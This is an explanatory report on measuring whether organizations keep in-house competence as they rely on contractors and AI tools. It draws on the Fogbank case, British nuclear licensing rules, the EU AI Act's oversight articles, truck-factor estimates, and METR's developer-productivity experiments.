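GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for the US Congress, explains how the program lost the ability to make Fogbank. The program kept few records of the process when it made the material in the 1980s. By 2000, almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities. A Los Alamos journal article, quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, confirms that most of the original personnel were unavailable and that their successors reconstructed the process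 from historical records.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, knew that this was one of the program's highest risks. It planned to build a new factory early enough to have two years for relearning the process, to practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider a substitute material. GAO found that it carried out none of the three properly:

1. The factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning.
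2. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, until NNSA moved the money to other weapons. Work resumed in 2004 and showed that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, but NNSA did less of it than it had planned.
3. NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. It returned to the idea in 2007.

In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead, due that September, was finished a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, including maintaining its technicians' skills.

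In the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, an NNSA spokesman denied that the department had lost its crucial skills, though he called retaining experienced scientists and training new ones an ongoing concern. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency later announced that it had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. The United States could still make the material, but not by the date it had set, and whether a capability has been retained always depends on how soon it is needed. Lost knowledge caused only part of the delay, because a dispute over safety rules and an unrealistic building schedule also held up the factory. Making a few small batches every year or two since the 1980s would probably have revealed the gaps in knowledge while some of the people who could fill them were still at work.

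US law now requires regular practice in weapons design and production more broadly. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains that the weapons laboratories have to retain their design and engineering ability without designing and testing new weapons. NNSA set up the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in 2016. The current statute, *Stockpile responsiveness program* in the U.S. Code, requires the government to "continually exercise" every capability needed to design, certify, produce and deploy nuclear weapons, and to pass on skills and direct experience from one generation of designers and engineers to the next. The statute lists prototypes, flight tests and plans for certification without nuclear explosions as ways to demonstrate these abilities.

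Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Launch helps ensure the readiness of nation’s nuclear weapons stockpile* (2025) describes one such exercise. In June 2025, the laboratory launched a full-size non-nuclear payload that its staff and partners had designed, built and tested in three years. It was the second of four flight tests that Los Alamos planned for the year. The launch is much better evidence than a list of qualified staff, because people had to design something, manufacture it and make it work with a new rocket. But the laboratory is reporting its own success, and a single prototype doesn't show that a factory could make hundreds. The exercise also wouldn't have revealed the Fogbank problem, which arose in manufacturing an old material rather than in designing something new.

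### Bans and outages as evidence

Sometimes a government or a failure removes an aid without a planned exercise. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023, until late April. Economists used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare software developers in Italy with those in other countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users. Among those who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing software on a given day, only 2.4 percent to begin with, fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no clear change. Interest in tools for getting around internet blocks rose, and Kreitmeir and Raschky thought time spent on workarounds probably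 explained the drop.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 users and different measures of output, and reached different results. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. *Beyond Code* (2025), which used another method to study open-source developers, found that productivity in Italy was 6.4 percent lower during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

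The ban is a weak test of working without AI because programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool made for writing code, and could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network. The results therefore show the effect of making ChatGPT harder to reach.

They show even less about lost skill. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months when the ban began, so people's skills had little time to fade. Output can also fall when a useful tool disappears, even if its users are as skilled as before. Suppose a programmer finished 10 tasks a week before adopting a tool, 13 with it, and 10 again during an outage. Output fell by 23 percent, but the programmer lost no skill. If output instead settled at 8 on similar tasks, that would suggest a loss, but only someone who knew the original figure of 10 could tell.

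A short outage can also hide a loss of skill. People may postpone difficult tasks, find another tool or wait, and the week's figures may look normal. Before treating an outage as evidence about skill, an organization would need results from before it adopted the tool, a record of which substitutes people used, and an outage long enough that they could no longer postpone the difficult work. Even an outage of one afternoon can show how long people took to start and what work piled up, if somebody kept a record.

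## How do auditors assess competence held in-house?

Some aids are hard to remove for a test. A nuclear power company, for example, can't easily dismiss the firm that designed its reactor just to see how it would manage. An auditor can instead examine the competence that the company keeps in-house. The auditor can also look further ahead than an exercise allows and may find, for instance, that the only person who understands a cooling system retires next spring.

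British nuclear regulation has an unusually detailed system for assessing in-house competence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites and publishes the guides that its inspectors use. The central rule is Licence Condition 36, which ONR's April 2026 inspection guide, *LC 36*, sets out in full. The licensee (the company that holds the site license) must provide enough money and people to operate the site safely. It must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, and ONR can order it to halt such a change.

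The rule doesn't define "enough", so most of the detail is in the guides. They are advice to inspectors rather than law, and a licensee may meet the condition in its own way.

Much of the concern about in-house competence comes from past accidents. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) lists events that decisions about contractors contributed to, including the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), an industry guide, adds the fatal explosion at Esso's plant in Longford, Australia, which followed the transfer of key experts away from the plant. Such accidents have several causes, so they justify assessing in-house competence but don't show how much is enough.

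### What has to stay in-house?

Four terms describe what the licensee must have. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent for the software team.

| Term | Meaning | Software team |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear baseline | The documented case that structure, staffing and competence are sufficient for nuclear safety | A list of everyone whose work could let a serious fault through, with the skills and numbers needed |
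| Core safety capability | The knowledge, experience and people that the licensee keeps within its own organization to stay in control | Those needed to decide whether the service is safe to run |
| Design authority | The function that understands the design and can reject changes to it | Those who know why the software is built as it is and can hold back a release |
| Intelligent customer | The ability to specify, supervise, judge and accept work done by others | The ability to judge what a contractor or an AI tool supplies |

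ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) calls for a baseline that covers more than the people needed to keep a plant shut down, unless that is all the site does. It also calls for the baseline to extend beyond supervisors, because a maintenance worker or the writer of a safety document can cause harm too. That harm may be delayed, as when a calculation error does no damage until a pump fails years later.

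The licensee has to justify the number of people in each role, allowing for leave, sickness and training. It does this with a utilization factor, the share of time a person is available to work. If a role has enough work for five full-time jobs and people are available 80 percent of the time, the licensee needs 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 people, so it should plan for seven. If those people also spend a quarter of their available time on other duties, it needs 5 / (0.8 × 0.75) = 8.3, or nine people. This calculation would have helped the team in the invented exercise, which had ten qualified reviewers on paper but only seven free to review.

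The design authority's job is to preserve knowledge of the design. ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) expects it to know why the design is as it is, what research it rests on, and what assumptions the designers made. It should report to the board, be independent of the people who run the plant, and have the power to reject a design change. It can also recommend that the plant stop operating.

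The guide also lists the ability to reproduce the design calculations, but according to a footnote, the licensee will normally get this ability through a close contract with a "Responsible Designer", often the firm that designed the plant. The licensee must then know enough to understand that firm's results and their consequences for the rest of the plant. It should also plan for the firm's insolvency or takeover.

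The regime therefore lets a licensee rely on contractors for some work it can't do itself, as long as it can check that work. In ONR's example, a contractor prepares a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe to operate. The licensee must be able to confirm that the contractor is qualified and has used a suitable method and the right data. It must also understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it, and take the lead in presenting the argument to the regulator, but it doesn't need to be able to do the detailed analysis itself.

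This is sensible, since few companies could employ every specialist they occasionally need. But if Gan is right that people learn to evaluate work by doing it, a licensee that contracts out all its analysis will eventually struggle to find people who can judge it well. The licensee could hire them from contractors, as long as the contractors' staff still do the work by hand.

### What does an inspector ask for?

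Inspectors first check that each post in the baseline has stated competence requirements and documented evidence that the person holding it meets them. In Britain, such a person is called SQEP, "suitably qualified and experienced". ONR says that "the mere occupation of posts is not sufficient", and tells inspectors to confirm that people can realistically do the job to the required standard and have time for it.

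They also look for evidence that the licensee checked its contractors' work. ONR suggests choosing some contracted activities and asking the licensee to explain:

1. How it decided that it needed outside expertise.
2. How it arrived at the specification.
3. How it assessed the technical quality of the bids, and why it chose this contractor.
4. How it monitored the effect of the work on safety.
5. How it decided that the result was good enough to accept.

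Inspectors also ask about unsafe or poor work by contractors, and whether the licensee found the problem itself. This may be their most informative question, because a company that has accepted hundreds of deliveries without rejecting any may have excellent suppliers or may be unable to tell when something is wrong. An auditor could likewise ask the software team for recent cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the analysis service, and for evidence of who was right.

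The licensee should also carry out a vulnerability analysis that identifies "singletons" (roles that only one person can fill), approaching retirements, posts held by contractors, and people with conflicting duties, such as an operator who also oversees the same operation. Each weakness needs a succession plan or some other way to cover the gap, and ONR expects a formal risk assessment when someone is absent for more than four weeks.

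The inspector tests this by talking to people at four levels: the board, the manager responsible for Licence Condition 36, other managers, and the workforce. The same subject can come up at several levels, so the inspector can compare answers. If managers describe a succession plan but the intended successor has never heard of it, the plan has probably not been put into practice.

### Controlling reorganizations

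An organization can also lose competence through a reorganization that nobody thinks of as a safety matter. Under ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), the licensee sorts each proposed change by the harm it could do if badly designed or carried out, before counting any planned safeguards. Licensees usually have four categories:

| Category | What happens before the change |
|---|---|
| 1 (most significant) | The licensee submits it in writing and waits for ONR's formal agreement |
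| 2 | The licensee submits it at least 20 working days in advance, and waits for agreement if ONR decides to review it |
| 3 and 4 | The licensee records it in a register, from which inspectors take samples |

The guide warns against "salami slicing", in which a licensee breaks a major change into small ones and assesses each separately. A licensee can do this unintentionally. Suppose the software team drops the second reviewer for low-risk changes, then moves two reviewers to another project, then stops training new staff to read access logs because the analysis service does it. Each decision looks minor, but together they remove much of the team's ability to work without the service. ONR therefore expects licensees to periodically review the combined effect of their changes.

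It suggests that the licensee may need to keep, for a while, the ability to reverse changes that could do serious harm. The same precaution would make sense for a company that replaces experienced checkers with an AI system, because if it dismissed them on the day the system started, it could not reverse the change.

Directly replacing one qualified person with another doesn't normally trigger this process, but ONR makes an exception when the replacement is a contractor. It treats employing a person and hiring one through another firm as different risks, even if the two are equally skilled.

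### When contractors count as in-house

In-house competence can include people the licensee doesn't directly employ. ONR regards direct employment as generally the most secure arrangement, but it also accepts "embedded contractors", who go through the licensee's induction and competence checks and work under its procedures and in its established culture. They can form part of the core safety capability and even act as the intelligent customer.

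The industry guide sorts outside help into three groups. Category 1 providers fill roles that the site continuously needs, and belong in a baseline. Category 2 providers do specific tasks, such as crane maintenance, and stay outside the baseline, though the licensee must be able to judge their work. Category 3 covers services that the licensee doesn't control, such as the fire brigade. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum advises licensees to keep the ratio of contractors to employees under review, so that they can still understand their own safety cases.

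Embedded contractors complicate any claim to independence. A licensee might fill every role in its baseline and still lose a third of its intelligent customers if one staffing company collapsed. ONR requires the baseline to show which roles contractors hold, so an auditor can count how many people would remain without a given supplier. Only a test or an exercise would show how well those people could cope.

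If an organization's baseline includes an AI system that checks work every day, the organization should list it as a dependency rather than as a member of staff. The system resembles a Category 1 provider because it fills a lasting role, but it has no career to plan and no experience to pass on to a successor, and a single update can change every copy of it.

### How much do the indicators show?

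ONR doesn't expect organizations to justify staffing with a detailed analysis of every task, because this would be impracticable. It puts more weight on indicators such as maintenance backlogs, excessive hours and the quality of work. These should include "leading" indicators, which give warning before something fails. Together, the indicators should cover whether the organization has enough people, whether they have the right skills, and whether it achieves nuclear safety.

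These indicators are good at revealing overload but much weaker at measuring retained capability, because they describe work done with the usual contractors and tools in place.

The guide also allows a well-established organization to justify its staffing level with "simple evidence" of adequate operational and safety performance at that level, though a bare statement that the present arrangement works is not enough. This comes close to the circular argument that Priem and Butler criticized, in which good results prove the capability that supposedly explains them. Good past performance may be reasonable evidence for a stable plant whose staff do much the same work as before, but it is poor evidence after a major change in tools.

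The baseline is one of several protections. ONR's principles call for workload reviews during emergency exercises, and nuclear regulators elsewhere set separate practice rules for reactor operators. The audit works best alongside such measures, because testers can use it to decide which posts to test first.

### Agencies, banks and overseers of AI

Other regulators have tried to stop organizations from outsourcing so much that they can no longer control the work. In the United States, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) requires federal employees to perform "inherently governmental" functions, which are those most closely tied to the public interest. Contractors may perform "critical" functions, which an agency needs to carry out and keep control of its mission, but the agency must have enough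 capable employees to manage the contractors and to keep critical operations going if one defaults.

The Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* describes the letter as guidance to agencies on identifying inherently governmental and critical functions, reserving the former for federal employees, and managing the latter. A 2012 correction, listed in Justia's *Executive Office of the President February 13, 2012*, clarified that the letter applies to both defense and civilian departments.

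The letter's current status is uncertain. In January 2026, Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave the procurement office's definition of an inherently governmental function. But the government is rewriting its procurement rules, and a notice from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) describes a new structure for the part on service contracts, which contains the ban on contracting out such functions. An agency should check that the letter still applies before relying on it. The distinction between inherently governmental functions and other work will probably outlast the letter, because the definition repeats the wording of an earlier statute.

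The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing address a similar risk, that a bank becomes an "empty shell" without the substance to keep its license. Management remains responsible for outsourced work and must keep enough resources to oversee it. In July 2025, the authority consulted on a revision that would cover a wider range of third-party services but leave technology services to the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The exit plans under that act come closer to testing what happens when a supplier leaves. The term "empty shell" describes the extreme case well, but it is less useful to a supervisor assessing a bank that has kept some experts, though too few.

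Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

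Neither article requires a test of whether that competence lasts. A company could train its overseers well in the first year, have them approve thousands of correct recommendations, and never find out whether they can still recognize a wrong one. The law allows unaided tests and regular practice, which a careful company could use to show that its overseers are competent, but it requires neither. A 2026 amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for systems in the act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and education, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

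### The truck factor

Nuclear licensees review their posts to find singletons, cases where only one person has a needed skill. Software teams can automatically make a rough estimate of their truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project unable to continue, because version-control systems record who changed each file. The name comes from asking how many developers a truck would have to hit to stop the project.

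Avelino, Passos and colleagues proposed a widely used way to estimate it in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). The method first gives each developer a score for each file, called the degree of authorship:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes by that developer, and AC is the number of changes by everyone else. The rest of the calculation is as follows:

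1. Divide each score by the highest score for the same file.
2. Count as an author anyone whose result is above 0.75, provided that the original score is at least 3.293.
3. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files.
4. Repeat until more than half of the files have no author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

Suppose Ana created a file and changed it ten times, and Ben changed it five times. Ana scores 5.46 and Ben 3.34, which is 61 percent of Ana's score, so only Ana counts as an author. If Ben had made ten changes, the scores would be 5.26 and 4.16. Ben's score would then be 79 percent of Ana's and he would count too, so the file would still have an author if Ana left.

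Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular GitHub projects and found that 65 percent had a truck factor of one or two. They then asked the developers, who agreed at least partly in 84 percent of valid answers that the method had identified the project's main authors. Only 53 percent were at least partly positive about the truck factor itself. It seems easier to find out who wrote most of the code than to predict what would happen if they left.

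A later study by Avelino and colleagues, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), examined what actually happened to 1,932 popular projects. Of these, 315 lost the core developers they depended on, and new core developers took over 128 of those 315, or 41 percent. Losing these people is clearly dangerous, but a project with a low truck factor can survive it. The projects were popular and open to anyone, so a company with private code might find it harder to attract a replacement.

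The score does not fall with time, so a developer who wrote a file eight years ago and has forgotten it may still count as its author. It also leaves out reviewers, who may understand a file well without having changed it.

AI-written code makes the problem worse. If Ana accepts ten changes from an assistant and saves them under her own name, the formula scores her as if she had written them, crediting her with knowledge she may not have. If the assistant saves them under its own account, the calculation may count it as an author, which can raise the truck factor even though no additional person understands the code. Excluding the assistant solves that problem, but a file that only the assistant wrote will then seem to have no author, even if a reviewer studied every line.

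A software team could label AI-written changes and calculate the truck factor twice, once crediting those changes to the people who accepted them and once leaving them uncredited. A large difference would point to files that nobody on the team may understand. The team could then ask the people who accepted the changes to explain those files, or to find a planted fault in them without AI.

### Form without function

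All these methods depend heavily on records, which show posts, training and past activity rather than present ability. A reviewer whose skill has faded still holds the same certificate. Even accurate records can mislead, for example when a company fills every post with qualified people who have not done the work for years.

In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe "isomorphic mimicry", in which organizations copy the outward forms of successful ones without acquiring their ability to get things done. A government can pass a model procurement law, set up an agency and publish its procedures while officials go on awarding contracts as before. Organizations benefit from this copying because funders and other outsiders can see the new forms more easily than they can see results. The copying can also delay improvement,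 since an organization that looks capable is under less pressure to become so.

They write mainly about governments in poor countries, and a nuclear licensee faces much closer technical scrutiny. But the incentive is similar wherever an outsider rewards visible arrangements. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum warns that compliance arrangements added on top of normal business encourage people to care about the appearance of compliance rather than its purpose.

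Besides reading records, auditors sample real work, ask people to explain their decisions, and compare answers from different levels of the organization. An employee needs more than a certificate to explain why the company accepted a contractor's analysis.

Sampling can expose a procedure that nobody follows, but a small sample can easily miss occasional failures. If a licensee failed to check one contract in ten properly, a random sample of ten would contain no bad case 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). With a sample of 30, the chance drops to 4 percent. Detection also depends on the inspector recognizing a bad check, which requires the inspector to be competent too.

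People can prepare for interviews, and someone who can explain a past decision may not be able to make the next one. Employees may also have done the sampled work with an aid that nobody mentioned. If an employee used an AI assistant to question a contractor's report, the file will contain sharp questions, and an auditor who reads it will see evidence of good checking without learning who or what did it.

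Auditors could reduce this weakness by adding a short unaided test. They could give the intelligent customer a few unfamiliar contractor reports, some sound and some with known faults, and ask which ones the company should accept, without the usual tools. The result would be a rough measure of the ability to judge contractors' work, which an organization chart doesn't measure.

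## What can unaided results be compared with?

Suppose a company's staff judge 14 of 20 contractor reports correctly in a short unaided test. The score alone doesn't show whether the staff have become worse, whether a tool caused any decline, or whether 14 is good enough. Each of these questions needs a different baseline.

| Baseline | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| The same people before they adopted the tool | Has their unaided ability changed? |
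| A similar group that works without the tool | Would it have changed anyway? |
| Teams that adopt the tool in random order | Did the tool cause the change? |
| An outside standard | Is the ability good enough now? |
| A part of the work kept in-house | How does a supplier's or tool's work compare with what our own people can do? |

### The same people before adoption

The Polish colonoscopy study compared doctors' unaided results before and after AI was introduced. An organization can do the same only if it tests people before they start using AI.

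Changes in staff can distort a comparison with a team's earlier results. Suppose ten reviewers each find 80 percent of faults unaided. Four leave, and their replacements, who have always worked with the analysis service, each find 55 percent. The team's average drops to 70 percent, although nobody has lost any skill. The 70 percent figure is the right one for planning, because the current reviewers would have to cope if the service were interrupted. To find out whether anyone has lost skill, the team has to compare the six who stayed with their own earlier scores, though those six may not be typical of the original ten.

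The task mix can change too. If the tool now handles the simple tasks, a test drawn from the work people still do will be harder than the old one. If testers keep some of the old cases secret and reuse them in the new test, they can see how much of the difference in results comes from the change in cases. The meaning of "unaided" may also change, because a search engine that used to return a list of links may now write the answer.

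### A similar group without the tool

A comparison group shows what would have happened without the tool. If the unaided scores of reviewers with the tool fall from 80 to 70 percent, and those of similar reviewers without it fall from 80 to 76, the tool's estimated effect is a drop of 6 points rather than 10. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. It is not valid if the most eager reviewers move to the group with the tool, if the other group is left with the older and simpler parts of the software, or if members of that group use their own AI without saying so.

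Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, more code updates needed revision, and reviewers made more comments. Reviewers in these firms may therefore be getting more practice at checking. But the study measured work done with the tools in place rather than unaided work. Firms also chose when to adopt the tools, so early adopters may have differed from late ones in other ways.

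### Teams that adopt in random order

Gan and Gan propose removing that choice with a stepped-wedge trial, in which every team eventually gets the tool, but in random order. Many companies already introduce software in stages, so randomizing the order takes little extra work.

The table shows invented unaided scores for three groups of teams. The test cases get harder over time, which lowers every team's score by one point a quarter. Each quarter of using the tool lowers a team's score by another three points.

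| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 (tool) | 72 (tool) | 68 (tool) |
| B | 80 | 79 | 75 (tool) | 71 (tool) |
| C | 80 | 79 | 78 | 74 (tool) |

Group A falls by 12 points over the year, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop to the tool. But in quarter 3, Group A is only 6 points below Group C, which hasn't started using the tool. Those 6 points are the effect of two quarters' use. By quarter 4 every group has the tool, so there is no group without it to compare with Group A after a third quarter of use. An organization interested in slow losses needs long gaps between one group's start and the next.

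Gan and Gan add that teams that work closely together should adopt the tool at the same time, so that its effects don't spread to teams still waiting for it. The analysis also has to account for the date, because more teams have the tool as time passes. They suggest randomly giving some teams extra training to see whether it prevents a decline.

The trial can still go wrong if people transfer between early and late teams, or if a manager sends difficult work to whichever teams have the tool. If the supplier replaces the tool halfway through, Group A will have spent months with a version that Group C never used, and the trial will no longer measure the effect of a single tool.

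### An outside standard

Unaided results can be compared with a fixed standard, such as a licensing exam or a regulator's minimum score, without earlier results or a comparison group. This comparison can show whether a team is good enough, but not whether it used to be better. Staff turnover doesn't affect the standard, but changes in the work do, because an exam written for last decade's software may omit the faults that matter today.

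Comparing people with their colleagues' current results, as the PERFORMS breast-screening scheme does, can also hide a shared decline. If all readers used the same AI program and declined by the same amount, their ranks would stay the same. A fixed pass mark on cases of constant difficulty would reveal the decline.

### METR's experiments

METR ran two experiments in which software developers did some of their tasks without AI. The experiments measured speed rather than loss of skill, but they are relevant here because the unaided condition became so hard to maintain.

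*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment, in which 16 developers did 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

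Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the 19 percent figure adjusts for the tasks assigned to AI, which happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. Developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists had predicted savings of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

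Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from this. AI was probably less useful because the developers knew their projects very well and because the projects were large and old. The tools also date from the first half of 2025.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the follow-up, which began in August 2025. It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. A negative figure means tasks took less time with AI.

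| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, from the first study (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, newly recruited (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR (2026) believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but regards these data as very weak evidence of how much. Its main reason is that people were avoiding the unaided work:

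- More developers than before declined to take part, because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI.
- Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they were withholding some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

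METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse, though METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more. There were less serious problems too. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks because they had AI, or produced work of different quality with it. Others had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

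Withheld tasks can bias the result severely. Suppose ten tasks would each take an hour unaided, and AI would cut that time by 10 percent on six of them and by 70 percent on the other four. The true saving across all ten is 34 percent. If developers withhold the four tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving will be 10 percent.

An outside reanalysis suggests that the bias could be substantial. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a time saving of 6 percent across the whole sample, but 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The developer who gained most was 25 percent faster. TFD estimated a saving of 20 percent by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones that gained most. This estimate is deliberately high, and no adjustment can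 replace the missing data.

### Measuring without an unaided group

METR listed six other ways to continue:

- shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay
- records of how developers use AI in ordinary work
- questionnaires
- fixed tasks that everyone does, with or without AI
- tests of AI agents working alone
- assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing

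Only the experiments with developers keep an unaided comparison. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task stops them from withholding particular tasks, but it makes recruitment harder and the estimate less precise. Giving developers fixed tasks also prevents this, but is less realistic. Google ran a fixed-task trial with 96 of its engineers, and *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI cut the time they spent on one complex task by about 21 percent, with a wide confidence interval.

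One METR researcher tried using a language model's estimates in place of an unaided group (METR, 2026). The model read 5,305 records of seven employees' sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates implied that AI made the work between 1.5 and 13 times faster. The researcher treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because people give AI the tasks it is good at and do some work only because AI makes it quick. The researcher also compared the model's estimates with only 34 human ones, and the model's were usually longer.

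A survey takes even less effort. When METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI, the median estimate was that it made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the gain in the *value* of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR doubts that the gains are this large, because developers in its first experiment had misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.

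The survey also suggests that an unaided group could be expensive. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, but it expects randomized trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. It suggests that a future survey actually take AI away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month. An employer that did this could test their unaided work during that month.

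In a later pilot, everyone had AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a reasonable way to compare two models, but it doesn't show what people can do without AI.

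Even a perfect measure of how much AI speeds up work would be a poor guide to retained capability, because the speed-up can grow when people get worse at working unaided. The gap between scores with and without a tool has the same problem. Suppose a developer takes 100 minutes to do a task without AI and 90 with it, a saving of 10 percent. If the developer's unaided skill fades until the task takes 120 minutes without AI, while the aided time stays at 90, the saving rises to 25 percent.

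METR depended on volunteers, whereas an employer can make unaided tests part of the job. But staff who resent the tests may not try very hard, so an organization would do better to start testing before people get used to the tool.

### Who decides the right answer?

All these comparisons assume that the tester knows which answers are right. An adjudicated case is one whose answer comes from a source independent of the people and tools under test. If the tool helped make the answer key, the key may contain the tool's mistakes.

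Suppose a team tests its reviewers on 200 changes, of which 100 are faulty, and uses the analysis service to make the answer key. The service misses ten of the faults, so the key lists 90 faulty changes and 110 sound ones. A reviewer who finds all 100 faults is credited with 90 and charged with ten false alarms, a rate of 9 percent (10 out of 110). A colleague who misses only the same ten faults as the service gets a perfect score. The test therefore ranks the weaker reviewer first, and it will also inflate the scores of anyone who has the service's help.

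Unaided results can be compared with errors planted in verified work, because the tester knows where those errors are. Later events can settle other cases, such as when a fault reaches users, but this takes time and misses faults that nobody notices. A panel of experts can decide the remaining cases if its members work separately and without the tool, though experts who have used the tool every day for years may still miss the same errors it does.

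### When two checks make the same mistakes

Organizations often use a second checker as their baseline, or as a replacement for the one they might lose. How much this adds depends on whether the two miss the same faults. If each misses a share *p* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

When each checker misses 10 percent of faults (*p* = 0.1) and their misses are independent, the correlation ρ is zero and both miss 1 percent of faults. If ρ is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. The chance that one checker misses a fault the other has missed is then 55 percent, compared with 10 percent if misses are independent. If ρ were 1, the second checker would catch nothing that the first had missed.

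Two checkers that agree more often do not necessarily catch more faults. Suppose each misses 10 percent of faulty items. If their misses are independent, they agree on 82 percent of those items, because both catch the fault in 81 percent and both miss it in 1 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 91 percent, but both miss the fault in 5.5 percent, so more faults get through.

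A team can estimate the correlation between two checkers' misses by giving both the same planted faults. If each misses 20 of 200, including 11 that both miss, the joint miss rate is 5.5 percent and the correlation is 0.5.

### Making and buying at once

Some manufacturers make part of an input themselves and buy the rest, so they can continually compare their own work with a supplier's. In *Why Do Firms Both Make and Buy?*, Parmigiani (2007) studied small manufacturers and concluded that doing both is a distinct choice rather than a halfway point between making and buying. Puranam, Gulati and Bhattacharya (2013) modeled the best mix in *How Much to Make and How Much to Buy?* In their account, each source can improve the other, because a firm that makes some of an input better understands what its supplier delivers, and a supplier's offer puts pressure on the firm's own plant.

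The software team could do something similar by writing a tenth of its changes without AI. It should choose those changes at random, as in a production test. The comparison becomes less reliable if the best programmers do all the unaided work, or if the tools they use for it gradually gain AI features.

When a team does only a small share of its work unaided, measuring its unaided fault rate precisely takes a long time. If it writes 20 changes a month unaided and a tenth of them are faulty, the measured fault rate has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points after one month and about 2 after a year. Writing a tenth of its changes unaided also doesn't show that the team could write all of them that way, which might take many more people.

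### Independent cost estimates

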